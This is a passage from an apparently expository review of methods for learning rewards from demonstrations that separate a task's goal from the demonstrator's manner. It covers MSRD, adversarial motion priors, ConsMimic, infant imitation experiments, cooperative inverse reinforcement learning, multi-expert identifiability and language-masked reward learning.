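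2. A discriminator, which uses Rᵢ in the same way that AIRL uses its learned function f, compares these performances with the demonstrations of strategy i.
3. The algorithm adjusts T and Sᵢ to separate the two sets better, minus a penalty of αᵢ times the average size of Sᵢ.
4. The policy for strategy i trains on the new Rᵢ.

The penalty creates the split. It applies to the strategy rewards Sᵢ but not to T, so the total penalty is lower when anything that helps explain all the demonstrators goes into T instead of every Sᵢ. The penalty therefore favors using the strategy rewards only for what distinguishes one strategy from the others.

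Suppose that everyone opens the door, and that each person's behaviour fits a different total reward for the arc: 1 for someone who likes wide swings, 0 for someone who doesn't mind, and −1 for someone who avoids them. The strategy rewards make up the difference between the shared reward and each person's total. With every αᵢ equal to 1, the algorithm looks for the shared reward that minimizes the sum of the absolute differences.

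| Total arc rewards to explain | Arc reward in T | Arc rewards in the strategy parts |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstrator: 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three demonstrators: 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Three demonstrators: 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, −1 |

With one demonstrator, MSRD puts the whole reward into T and leaves the strategy reward empty, so T, which is meant to hold only the task reward, also contains the arc. With three demonstrators whose tastes differ, it separates the two as intended. In the last row, two of the three swing wide, and MSRD puts the arc back into the task reward and records the third person's indifference as a dislike. MSRD thus needs several demonstrators, and most of them must not share a habit, because it would count that habit as part of the task.

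#### What the split recovered

Chen and colleagues tested MSRD on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum on a moving cart and making a one-legged hopper go forward. They used 20 strategies for the pendulum, many of which kept it at a particular angle, and two for the hopper, hopping and crawling. They had trained the demonstrators, so they knew the true task and strategy rewards and could compare the learned rewards with them. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. For the strategy rewards, they trained AIRL separately on each strategy.

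| Reward recovered | MSRD | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, task | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Hopper, task | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Pendulum, strategies (average) | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| Hopper, hopping | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Hopper, crawling | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The recovered task reward for the pendulum is highest when the pendulum is upright, while one strategy reward favours leaning left and another favours leaning right. Sixteen of the 20 strategy rewards scored performances of their own strategy highest. Chen and colleagues think AIRL did badly on the pendulum task because it mixed the task reward with the preferences of some strategies. If so, the reward it learned for the goal also included some of the demonstrators' manner.

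The test suited the method, though, because the simulated demonstrators had trained on the sum of a task reward and a diversity reward, which is the structure MSRD assumes. The advantage on the pendulum strategies is also only just significant (one-tailed p = 0.043).

In the table-tennis experiment, ten students guided a robot arm by hand to return a ball with a push, a slice or a topspin stroke, forehand and backhand. After 30 minutes of training on each strategy, the robot hit 83 per cent of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90 per cent. The learned task reward was modestly higher for successful returns, as it should be, averaging 1.48 compared with 1.28 when the researchers altered the same recordings so that the return failed.

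Each student first watched a video of the stroke, and the researchers kept only the recordings that closely resembled it, so the manner did not come from the students' own habits. The labels named strokes rather than people. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can learn a named technique separately from the goal, but it gives no evidence that MSRD could isolate one person's own way of hitting a ball.

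### A written task reward with a learned style

When only one style of movement is available, the usual solution is to write the task reward by hand instead of inferring it. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach for simulated characters, using *adversarial motion priors*. Earlier methods rewarded a character for matching a motion clip moment by moment, which requires a clip that fits the task and a way to choose which clip to follow. With a motion prior, the clips need not show the task. For example, clips of ordinary walking can shape how a character moves toward a target that appears in none of them.

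The documentation of Rofunc, a robot-learning software library, gives the total reward as

r = w_G · r_G + w_S · r_S

where r_G is the task reward and r_S the style reward. The style reward comes from a discriminator, much as in GAIL, but this one looks at two consecutive states instead of a state and an action, so the clips need no record of motor commands. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, state the formula as

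r_S = max(0, 1 − 0.25 · (D − 1)²)

Training pushes the discriminator's output D towards 1 for movements from the clips and towards −1 for the character's own. The style reward is 1 when D is 1, 0.75 when D is 0, and 0 when D is −1. The discriminator receives only the features of the state that the designer selects, so only what those features capture can count as style.

The two weights are hard to set in practice. In an example with only two features, Lee and Popović found that fewer than 2 per cent of the possible weightings gave acceptable behaviour. Wen and colleagues point out that hand-tuned weights also don't guarantee that the robot will still do its job, especially when the demonstrations don't suit the task, as when a robot that has to climb stairs is given clips of walking on flat ground.

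### Limiting what style can cost

ConsMimic, the method that Wen and colleagues developed at ETH Zurich, replaces the fixed weight with a limit on how much task performance the robot may give up for style. The learner solves

maximise v_S(π) subject to v_G(π) ≥ α · v_G*

Here v_S and v_G are the expected total style and task rewards under policy π, v_G* is the best task total so far, and α is a fraction that the engineer chooses. The robot first trains on the task alone to get an initial value for v_G*. If it later does better on the task, the software raises v_G*.

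The learner handles the limit with a *multiplier* λ, a number that sets the price of falling short on the task:

min over λ, max over π: v_S(π) + λ · (v_G(π) − α · v_G*)

λ rises while the robot is below the limit, which gives the task more weight, and falls once the robot is above it, which gives style more weight. To keep training stable, the software converts λ into a share, sigmoid(λ), and gives that share of each policy update to the task and the rest to style. Task and style count equally at λ = 0, and the task gets 88 per cent at λ = 2.

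For the flexible arm, the best task total is 0.90. If α is 0.9, the limit is 0.81, which the wide swing just meets, so the arm can adopt the demonstrator's arc every time. If α is 0.95, the limit is 0.855, and the arm can still swing wide on half its attempts and reach straight on the others, because the limit applies to the average. An engineer who needs every attempt to be fast would have to set the limit differently.

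Wen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a simulated arm that had to reach a target quickly, with demonstrations that followed a wavy path. With α at 1, the arm did not follow the wave; at 0.9, it combined the wave with a fairly direct reach; and at 0.8, it followed the demonstration fully. The style reward in this experiment measured distance from the demonstrated path, without a discriminator.

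The researchers also trained the four-legged robot ANYmal and the humanoid GR1 to walk at commanded speeds, and compared ConsMimic with training that used fixed style weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. They scored imitation by using dynamic time warping to measure how far each movement was from the demonstrations. A weight of 0.5 gave the closest imitation, but the humanoid trained with it failed on stairs and stepping stones. ConsMimic performed the tasks nearly as well as training without style, and it imitated the demonstrations better than every alternative that could do the tasks.

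Wen and colleagues had the real ANYmal run out and back eight times at two metres a second. The ConsMimic policy used an average of 1,143 joules of mechanical work, 14.5 per cent less than the 1,337 joules used by the task-only policy. Both figures varied by about 500 joules, so the saving is uncertain. The change in gait is clearer. Each foot stayed in the air for 0.37 seconds per step with the ConsMimic policy and 0.28 seconds with the task-only policy, with a spread of 0.04 seconds or less.

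The robots did not keep everything about the recorded movement. Training tended to settle on a fragment of the walking cycle, so Wen and colleagues averaged the style reward for each movement with that of its mirror image. This raised GR1's symmetry score on all three kinds of terrain, including from 0.64 to 0.72 on the stepping stones. But a limp on the left leg now earns the same style reward as one on the right, so an engineer who wanted to keep a demonstrator's limp could not use this version of the reward to specify which leg should limp.

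### Controls for speed and force

Another approach gives the operator a separate control for each aspect of manner. Oishi, Sakaino and Tsuji (2025), in *Imitation Learning Based on Disentangled Representation Learning of Behavioral Characteristics*, built a system that lets a person tell a robot to wipe a whiteboard faster or harder while it is wiping. The system learns a policy directly, without a reward, but it addresses the same problem of adjusting manner without changing the task.

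A person operates the robot remotely and labels each recording by speed (slow, moderate or fast) and force (weak, moderate or strong). A neural network compresses short pieces of movement into three numbers and learns to reconstruct the movement from them. During training, a second network predicts the force label from one of the numbers and the speed label from another, which pushes each number to represent one aspect of manner. To change the robot's speed, the operator changes the speed number.

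In the better of two versions tested by Oishi and colleagues, the robot wiped successfully at all nine settings. Its error in matching the speed each setting called for was 0.22, compared with about 1 for a network trained without labels. Its error for force was 0.63, and the force control also affected the speed. In the other version, the control meant for force tracked speed better than the speed control did.

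The separation failed when the robot had to pick up a block and put it down on the left, in the centre or on the right. The robot completed the task, but neither control worked properly in either version. Oishi and colleagues suggest that a continuous control is poorly suited to three distinct locations. Location is also closer to a goal than to a manner. The speed control, which had worked for wiping, failed too, so labels for speed and force don't guarantee a clean separation, even when a person has deliberately varied both.

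### What one demonstration leaves to the designer

Suppose an engineer has only the cabinet video and wants separate rewards for goal and manner. MSRD would put everything into the task reward. With a motion prior or ConsMimic, the engineer would write a reward for the open door and train the style reward on the arm's movement. This could work well, but the engineer, not the learner, would have decided what counts as goal and what counts as manner. Another engineer, convinced that the demonstrator cared about the arc, could write the arc into the task reward and leave the rest to style. Both systems would train normally, so the training would not show which engineer was right.

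The task rewards in ConsMimic show how much of a robot's manner a designer can decide in advance. The reward for the ANYmal robot has 12 terms, and only two of them reward the commanded motion. The other ten govern how the robot moves, with penalties for jerky commands, a tilted body and high energy use, and a bonus for keeping the feet in the air. Much of this is manner, since the robot could reach the right speed without it. But these terms are part of the task reward, which the limit protects, so the demonstrations can influence only the aspects of manner that the terms leave open.

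A mistake in the division can produce the wrong behaviour. If the task reward for the robot carrying coffee covers only the cup's arrival, ConsMimic would let the robot tilt the cup whenever holding it level slowed it too much. The choice of style features can also interfere with the task. ANYmal's style features included its velocity, and the clips mostly showed it trotting forwards, so when the task was to walk sideways, the style reward penalised the movement the task required.

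One argument for this approach is that the designer usually knows the goal. A reward for an open door is easy to write, but the gait of a particular dog or the caution of a particular person is hard to put into a formula, so it makes sense to learn the manner from the demonstration. If the goal is known, designers can learn a good deal about manner from one demonstration. Liu, Hertzmann and Popović needed only one short recording because they could treat the footholds as given.

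A separate reward for manner still does not identify which parts of the manner are worth keeping. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that ConsMimic does not distinguish useful features of a demonstration from harmful ones. A misjudged reach and its correction earn style reward just as the arc does, and the robot will copy them if it can do so within the limit on task performance.

A single recording also doesn't show how the demonstrator would move in another scene. The cabinet demonstrator's arc may pass 30 centimetres from both the straight line to the handle and a pot on the counter. A style reward could measure either distance and fit the video perfectly. If somebody moves the pot, a reward based on distance from the pot keeps the arm away from it, while a reward based on distance from the line sends the arm along the old arc, even if the pot is now in the way.

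## Is an unusual movement evidence of a purpose?

A detour like the one in the cabinet video can reflect a preference, a habit or a bodily limit. A learner that assumes a nearly optimal demonstrator has to infer a reward for something along the detour, because such a demonstrator would have taken the shorter path if they had wanted only to open the door. A learner that allows for habit or bodily limits can leave the detour out of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone can't show which assumption is right, so the learner has to start with one.

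### How the assumed rationality changes the inference

In the flexible-arm example, the reward for an open door came to 0.90 for a straight reach and 0.81 for a wide swing. A demonstrator who also liked the arc got 0.99 from the swing. Suppose that demonstrators follow the maximum-entropy model, but with each route's total reward multiplied by a number β. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a high β they nearly always take the better route. Then

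P(wide | wants only the door) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.09β))

P(wide | also likes the arc) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.09β))

Dividing the probability for the arc-lover by the other gives exp(0.09β), which is how strongly one wide swing favours a liking for arcs.

| Assumption about the demonstrator | Odds in favour of liking the arc |
|---|---|
| Chooses at random (β = 0) | 1 to 1 |
| Fairly reliable (β = 10) | 2.5 to 1 |
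| Very reliable (β = 50) | 90 to 1 |
| Very reliable, but swings wide from habit one time in ten | 9 to 1 |
| Unable to reach straight, at any β | 1 to 1 |

So the same swing can be overwhelming evidence of a preference or no evidence at all. Even an occasional habit makes a large difference. Without one, a very reliable demonstrator who wants only to reach the door would swing wide about once in 90 attempts. A habit that shows up one time in ten makes the swing about ten times as common among people who have no preference for it.

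### The adult who lit a lamp with her forehead

People often have to interpret an odd act they have seen only briefly. In a 1988 study by Meltzoff, 14-month-old infants watched an adult lean forward and light up a box by touching it with the forehead. A week later, about two thirds of them did the same, although a hand would have worked. None of the infants who hadn't seen the demonstration used their foreheads.

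*Beyond rational imitation*, by Király, Csibra and Gergely, describes how Gergely, Bekkering and Király changed the experiment in 2002. Some infants saw an adult whose hands lay free on the table. Others saw the adult pretend to be cold and hold a blanket round herself with both hands. Nine of the 13 infants who saw free hands (69 per cent) copied the head touch, compared with three of the 14 who saw occupied hands (21 per cent). All of them also pressed the lamp with their hands.

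Gergely and his co-authors concluded that infants judge whether an action is reasonable in its circumstances. Holding the blanket explains why the adult uses the forehead, just as a stiff elbow explains the arc. When the adult's hands are free, nothing visible explains the choice, so the infants supposedly infer that using the head has some advantage.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum gave this kind of reasoning a formal version in 2009, under the name *inverse planning*. An observer assumes that people plan more or less rationally towards their goals, then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the movement:

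P(goal | movement, situation) ∝ P(movement | goal, situation) · P(goal)

The mathematics is close to inverse reinforcement learning, but Baker and colleagues meant it as a model of how people understand one another. The situation includes any obstacles and can also include the limits of the demonstrator's body.

Suppose one demonstrator in ten likes wide arcs and, independently, one in ten has a stiff elbow that prevents a straight reach. With β at 50 and no habits, seeing a single wide swing raises the observer's probability that this demonstrator likes arcs from 10 to 50 per cent. If the observer then learns that the elbow is stiff, the probability drops back to 10 per cent, because the elbow fully explains the swing. If the observer instead learns that the elbow bends freely, the probability rises to 91 per cent. On the 2002 interpretation, the infants treated the blanket much as this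 observer treats the stiff elbow, as an explanation for the unusual movement.

#### Do infants really reason this way?

Paulus and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, *motor resonance*: infants copy an action more readily when it matches how their own bodies would perform it. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) summarises the experiments. Infants put their hands on the table for balance when they lean forward, so the adult's posture matches theirs only if her hands are on the table too. Infants copied most when the adult's hands lay free on the table or rested there on two balls, and less when she held her hands in the air, even though they were free. When Paulus and colleagues mounted the lamp so that infants could lean forward without support, the difference in copying between free and occupied hands disappeared.

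Some of these experiments can be interpreted in other ways. In one, a large button held the blanket closed while the adult's hands hung free underneath, and the infants copied less than when her hands were visible. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that infants may not know what a button does and may have assumed she was holding the blanket. That explanation doesn't apply to the experiment in which the adult's hands were raised.

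Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket distracted the infants. They first reproduced the 2002 result, with 71 per cent of infants copying the adult when her hands were free and 29 per cent when they were occupied. For another group, the adult wrapped herself in the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played ball without using her hands. By the time she lit the lamp, the infants were used to the blanket, and 73 per cent copied her. The rational account predicts that few of these infants would copy her, since they had even longer to notice that her hands were occupied. The researchers also tried to distract infants from an adult with free hands by placing two red smiley faces on the table, but the result was less conclusive. Eight of 15 infants copied her, which did not differ significantly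 from either of the original conditions.

Heimann and colleagues tested 63 children and found that 46 per cent copied the head touch whether the adult's hands were visible or covered. The adult did not shiver or say she was cold, so the children may not have understood why she had wrapped herself up.

Two of the three researchers who ran the 2002 study have since revised their explanation. They and Csibra say that the original account could not be falsified, because it treated both copying and not copying as signs of rational inference. In their new experiment, the adult either made eye contact with the infant and called its name, or performed the same act without addressing it. When she addressed the infants, 65 per cent copied the head touch if her hands had been free, and 24 per cent if they had been occupied. When she did not address them, the two rates did not differ significantly. The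 infants watched for similar lengths of time in all conditions, which makes distraction a less likely explanation.

Király and colleagues conclude that infants treat an act addressed to them as a lesson, so when an adult lights a lamp with her head for no visible reason, they learn that the lamp should be operated that way. Infants rarely copied the act when the adult addressed them but stopped two centimetres short of the lamp and it stayed dark, so they apparently also need to see the act produce a result.

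The infants also copied only part of the adult's manner, generally using the head but not her exact movement. Of the 28 who imitated her in the experiment that compared addressing infants with ignoring them, only three used the forehead on their first attempt. Ten used the mouth, others used the nose or a cheek, and eight brought their heads close without touching the lamp.

These studies are weak evidence that infants reason about constraints, because the groups had about 15 infants each and replications have conflicted. Even if infants do reason this way, they can reach the wrong conclusion. The lamp lit every time infants used their hands, but only about two thirds of those who used their heads lit it. The adult did have a purpose in using her forehead, but it was to run the experiment, and her choice did not show a better way to light the lamp.

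### Copying steps that do nothing

Horner and Whiten's 2005 puzzle-box study compared children with chimpanzees. A demonstrator used a series of actions, some of them unnecessary, to get a reward out of a box. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reports that when the box was opaque, chimpanzees copied all the actions about as often as children did. When the box let them see which actions had no effect, chimpanzees tended to drop those actions, while children kept them. The children were three and four years old, but *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that later studies found the same behaviour in adults and in several cultures.

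The chimpanzees needed to see how the box worked before they could separate the goal from the manner. Similarly, a robot that can simulate the cabinet door can test whether the arc helps to open it, but it can't learn from that test whether the demonstrator cared about the arc.

Children may keep the useless steps because they see them as the proper way to do things. Király and colleagues cite a study by Kenward in which preschoolers copied actions they had already discovered to be unnecessary, apparently treating them as norms. Teaching can't be the whole explanation. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. An accomplice posing as a visitor opened it in front of people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Most children and adults who watched copied every unnecessary action, though no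 one had offered to teach them.

This habit of copying can waste effort, because demonstrators can be inefficient through "habit, error, or lack of experience", as *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* points out. Copying makes more sense when leaving out a step that matters would be worse than wasting a little effort. Joshi and colleagues' learner keeps the arc for much the same reason.

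*What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn* reviews the cues that sometimes lead children to drop the demonstrator's manner. They are less likely to copy an action if the adult says "Whoops" afterwards than if she says "There". They are also less likely to copy how a hand moves if it ends up on a dot than at an unmarked spot on a table. The dot gives the movement an obvious goal, and without an obvious goal, the movement itself may seem to be the point.

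### When the demonstrator is trying to teach

A demonstrator who knows that someone is learning from them has a reason to move differently. *Moving higher and higher* describes "motionese", the exaggerated movements parents make when showing infants how to do something. A slow or curved path towards an object can make it clearer which object the parent intends to reach.

Suppose the kitchen has two cabinet doors side by side. A straight reach could be heading for either handle until the last moment, while a wide swing to the left shows early that the demonstrator means to open the left door. The swing signals the goal to anyone watching, so a robot working alone would gain nothing by repeating it. Yet a similarity reward would preserve the swing, and a separate manner reward would wrongly record it as the demonstrator's style.

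Ho, Littman and colleagues tested this distinction with people in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). Participants who were trying to teach a task behaved differently from those who were just doing it, broadly as a Bayesian model of teaching predicted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms also learned better from the teaching demonstrations, even though these algorithms assume the demonstrator is just doing the task.

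In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues explain why a good teacher should depart from expert behaviour. They describe a game between a human and a robot (unrelated to the goal-inference method also abbreviated CIRL). Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. In the version closest to learning from demonstrations, the human acts first while the robot watches, then the robot acts alone.

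In their small example, the human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At θ = 0.49, a human who ignored the robot would make two staples, because staples are worth slightly more.

| Human's choice at θ = 0.49 | Human's output is worth | Robot then makes | Robot's output is worth | Total |
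|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

By making one paperclip and one staple, the human loses 0.02 in immediate reward but gains 4.1 from the robot's next action. A robot that assumed the human was maximising immediate reward would conclude that paperclips and staples are worth exactly the same, which is slightly wrong but leads to the right action. In the best joint solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert acting alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

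For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues choose the demonstration τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η · ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here θ is a list of reward weights, φ(τ) is the list of feature totals in the demonstration, and φ_θ is the list the robot would expect from someone with those weights. The first term is the reward the demonstrator earns. The second penalises a demonstration that would mislead a feature-matching robot, and η sets the size of the penalty.

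An experiment compared an expert demonstrator with a teaching demonstrator on a simulated grid with more than one region of high reward. The expert went straight to the best region and stayed there, so the robot learned where that region was but little else. The teacher visited two good regions, and the robot inferred a reward much closer to the true one. Over 500 randomly chosen rewards, with either three or ten features, teaching demonstrations gave better results than expert ones on every measure. Because the demonstrators were algorithms, the experiment shows that teaching is worthwhile but not that people do it. The evidence that people do comes from Ho and his colleagues.

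The detour between the two regions is part of the teaching, and the robot doesn't need to repeat it. In the grid experiment, the robot started its own task from a random position and planned a path using the inferred reward. A reward for similarity to the demonstration would have taught it to repeat the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied β, which sets how close to optimal the robot assumes the demonstrator to be. The robot did best with an intermediate value. If it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration. If it assumed perfect behaviour, many different rewards had the same best path, so the demonstrator could not show which one was right.

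A robot that assumes every demonstrator is teaching could make the opposite mistake and interpret an arc the demonstrator makes out of habit as a signal about which door to open or how to open it. A silent video of a gripper and a cabinet contains nothing like the eye contact that seemed to matter to the infants.

### Learning the demonstrator's biases

A learner could try to learn how a particular demonstrator turns goals into movements, instead of assuming a level of rationality. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They modelled the demonstrator's planning with a *differentiable planner*, a planning procedure with internal numbers that training can adjust, and trained it on behaviour.

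Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could give a better estimate of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But a differentiable planner is only an approximation, and using one in place of an exact planner reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it. They recommend combining learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases.

One demonstration would not be enough to learn someone's planner, because the robot needs examples of what that person does when the robot already knows something about the reward. An engineer could ask the cabinet demonstrator to touch a series of marks as quickly as possible. If the arm still swings wide, habit or a bodily limit becomes a more likely reason for the arc in the cabinet video. If the arm reaches straight, the arc probably had something to do with the cabinet. This test only works if the demonstrator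 plans the same way in both tasks, which the robot can't confirm from the cabinet video.

A bias can be useful to a learner that knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person can head for either of two rewards near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner can't tell from their path which one they prefer. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, up in one case and down in the other. A learner that knows the person is optimistic can tell from the direction which reward is larger, while one that assumes rationality might conclude that the person doesn't mind falling in.

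## What added information separates goal from manner?

If one recording of a wide swing fits both a demonstrator who likes arcs and one who only wants the door open, an engineer needs more information to tell them apart. The engineer can collect more recordings, such as the same person using a different arm, other people opening the cabinet, or related tasks. The engineer can also ask the demonstrator about the original recording.

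| Added information | What it can rule out | Main cost | With one demonstration of the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, different body or scene | Manner forced by the first body or scene | A second set-up and new recordings | Not enough, since it needs at least two |
| Other people doing the task | Habits and tastes that differ between people | Recordings labelled by person | Not enough |
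| Related tasks | Some habits that recur in every task | Hundreds of recordings | Possible, but hardly tested |
| An instruction in words | Features that the instruction doesn't concern | A sentence, and a model that can interpret it | Possible after training on other demonstrations |
| Labels showing when the task is complete | Movements that also occur before success | A label for each frame | Possible, but tested only with three or more |
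| A comparison of two performances | Whichever manner the person likes less | A second performance and a judgement | Yes |

### The same person with a different arm

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) work out when a second expert resolves the ambiguity that the first leaves about the reward, in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their experts earn a small bonus for varying their actions, much like maximum-entropy demonstrators, and the learner knows each expert's complete policy. One such expert determines the reward only up to potential shaping by a function v that can assign any number to each state, which leaves one free number per state.

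Suppose a second expert has the same reward but acts in an environment with different dynamics or discounts the future differently. Both policies must fit that reward, which gives one equation for each state-action pair. With |S| states, the unknowns are the 2|S| values of the two experts' v functions. Rolland and colleagues prove that these equations determine the reward, up to an added constant, exactly when 2|S| − 1 of them are independent.

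In the stiff-arm example, a reward of 1 for the open door and a penalty of 1 for reaching straight each explained the wide swing. Watching the same person operate a flexible arm distinguishes the two rewards, because the person will reach straight if they want the door open but keep swinging wide if they dislike reaching straight.

The learner can sometimes tell goal from manner even when the full condition fails and the reward can't be identified completely. The arm has three states (start, widest point and door open) and two commands (swing and reach), so the theorem requires five independent equations. Suppose the flexible elbow only changes what happens when the arm reaches straight from the start. With γ at 0.9 for both arms, there are only four independent equations, which leave the number assigned to the widest point undetermined. But that number only shapes the reward, so it can't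 affect whether the swing or the straight reach scores higher.

The condition held in all 100 randomly generated environments that Rolland and colleagues checked. It also held on a 10-by-10 grid where some of each expert's moves went in a random direction, more often for one expert than for the other. It always fails if the environment contains something that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather. However, the rewards that fit may still have the same optimal policy in a new environment, and a second theorem gives the condition for this. On a grid with wind, recordings of four experts under different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal policy for any other pattern, although the reward remained ambiguous.

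The method assumes that all the experts share one reward, and this is its main limitation for separating manner from goal. A person who likes arcs will swing wide with either arm, and the method will correctly include the arc in the reward. A habit that persists when the arm changes will look the same as a preference. Changing the body or the scene therefore removes the manner that the original body or scene imposed, but not the demonstrator's tastes.

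The theorems also assume complete policies, which one recording with each arm would not provide. Rolland and colleagues note that a single expert who adapts to a changing environment would work as well as several experts. For the cabinet, an engineer could, with little effort, move the pot and ask for a second demonstration. If the arc moves with the pot, the pot is probably the reason for the arc.

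### Other people doing the same task

Recordings from different people can help separate personal tastes and habits from the goal. In the earlier example, the arc had no weight in the reward because exactly half of the ten recordings included it. If one person who swings wide supplies 40 recordings and another who reaches straight supplies ten, the same calculation gives the arc a weight of 1.24. The learned reward then favours arcs only because the first person recorded more.

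Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, keep each expert's recordings separate. They assume that all the experts pursue the same task but that each also has preferences of their own. Their method borrows a principle from research on causality, which is to rely only on relationships that hold in every source of data. For each expert e, it adds the penalty

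D(e) = ‖ E_e[φ] − E_model[φ] ‖²

where φ is the list of feature totals for a performance, E_e is the average over that expert's recordings, and E_model is the average the current reward predicts.

With 40 wide swings and ten straight reaches, the model predicts an arc in 78 per cent of performances. The squared gap is 0.05 for the person who swings wide and 0.60 for the person who reaches straight, and no weight on the arc can bring both to zero. But the penalty also trains the neural network that produces the features, so training can lower the penalty by making the features less sensitive to the arc. Making them less sensitive to the open door would lower it much less, because the door is open in everyone's recordings and one prediction can fit them all.

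Ovinnikov and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where all the experts had the same start and destination but took three different routes, with far more recordings of one route than of the others. Ordinary maximum-entropy learning overfitted the recorded routes. With the penalty, the reward reflected the different routes and depended less on which group had supplied the data. In a second grid, where five groups all travelled right, the penalised reward rose in that direction, while the ordinary one fitted the individual paths. The researchers judged these results from maps of the reward, but the experiment is close to the cabinet problem because the goal is fixed and only the manner varies.

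Their larger tests are less relevant to manner because the demonstrations had no distinct styles. They trained rewards for five simulated walking bodies on ten demonstrations each, which they varied by adding random noise to some of the expert's actions. They then changed the physics and trained new policies on the learned rewards. When they changed the bodies' mass, the penalty gave the highest average true reward in 14 of 15 combinations of body and learning algorithm. With AIRL, the four-legged Ant's score rose from 581 to 1,880. The scores varied widely between runs, and the researchers had to choose the penalty's strength separately for each environment, which they call the method's main practical limitation.

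The penalty doesn't help with a single demonstration, because it then compares the model with the same recording the learner is already fitting. It also can't remove a habit that everyone shares, and neither can Multi-Style Reward Distillation.

### Recordings of related tasks

A demonstrator who swings wide when opening a cabinet, pressing a button and pulling a lever probably isn't doing so because the cabinet requires it. Recordings of one person doing several tasks could therefore reveal a habit that recordings of one task can't.

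Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, use related tasks for a different purpose, to help an agent learn a new task from a few demonstrations when the objects may be in new places. Their method is called MPG, short for Multitask discriminator Proximity-Guided IRL. Its reward has two parts:

R(s,a,s′) = d(s,a) + λ · [p(s) − p(s′)]

The first part, d, is a discriminator. Given a demonstration of a task, a state and an action, it estimates whether an expert doing that task would have produced that state and action. It is trained on positive examples from other recordings of the same task, and on negative examples from recordings of different tasks and from the agent's own attempts.

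The second part rewards the agent for moving closer to states in the demonstrations. The function p estimates how many steps away those states are. Training fixes p at 0 for the expert's states and raises it for all other states, but p can rise by no more than a fixed amount for each step of the agent's path. An agent that has dropped a block or strayed from the demonstrated states can use this reward to return to them.

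As in potential shaping, the differences in p nearly all cancel over a whole performance. If a wide swing and a straight reach start in the same place and both end in a demonstrated state, the second part gives them the same total, apart from discounting. Any lasting preference for the demonstrator's manner must therefore come from the discriminator.

For a given state and action, let x be how often it occurs in the recordings of the task, y how often it occurs in the other tasks and z how often the agent produces it. The best possible discriminator outputs

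d = x / (x + y + z)

If the experts swing wide equally often in every task and the agent never does, the swing scores 0.5. Pulling the cabinet handle, which occurs only in the cabinet task, scores 1, and a straight reach, which no expert makes, scores 0. The related tasks have halved the reward for the swing, but the agent still gains by adopting it.

Liu and Zhang tested MPG on nine simulated tasks: a maze, block stacking and seven tasks for a robot arm. They gave it between two and 25 demonstrations of each target task, plus 200 of each related task. On average, it succeeded 81.2 per cent of the time, 24.7 percentage points above the strongest competing method on each task. Without the related tasks, its performance fell in most environments to about what the second part of the reward achieved alone.

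These results concern new layouts, not manner. The researchers varied the positions of the objects, the table and the arm, and used scripts or planning programs to produce the demonstrations. The closest they came to testing manner was an illustration on an empty grid, with one demonstration of the new task and 200 of each of three other tasks. In that illustration, the discriminator also rewarded some ways of reaching the goal other than the demonstrated one.

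MPG has another drawback for transferring the goal alone. Its reward develops together with the policy, and Liu and Zhang say it can't be reused to train a new policy from scratch. An engineer therefore couldn't use the reward learned on a stiff arm to train a flexible one.

### Saying what matters

The easiest information to add to a demonstration is a written instruction. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and uses a large language model to work out which parts of the state the instruction concerns. The model returns a *mask*, a list with a 1 for each relevant number in the state and a 0 for each irrelevant one. For the laptop instruction, a correct mask marks the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant.

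The reward r(s | ℓ) is a neural network that takes in the state s and the instruction ℓ. It trains on the usual maximum-entropy objective plus a penalty for responding to anything outside the mask:

L_mask = E[ Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · | r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ) | ]

J = L_IRL + λ · L_mask

Here mⱼ is the mask's entry for the j-th number in the state, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with random noise between 0 and 1 added to that number. The penalty is the amount by which the noise changes the reward, and the factor (1 − mⱼ) removes this penalty when the number is relevant. L_IRL measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations, and λ sets the balance between L_IRL and the penalty.

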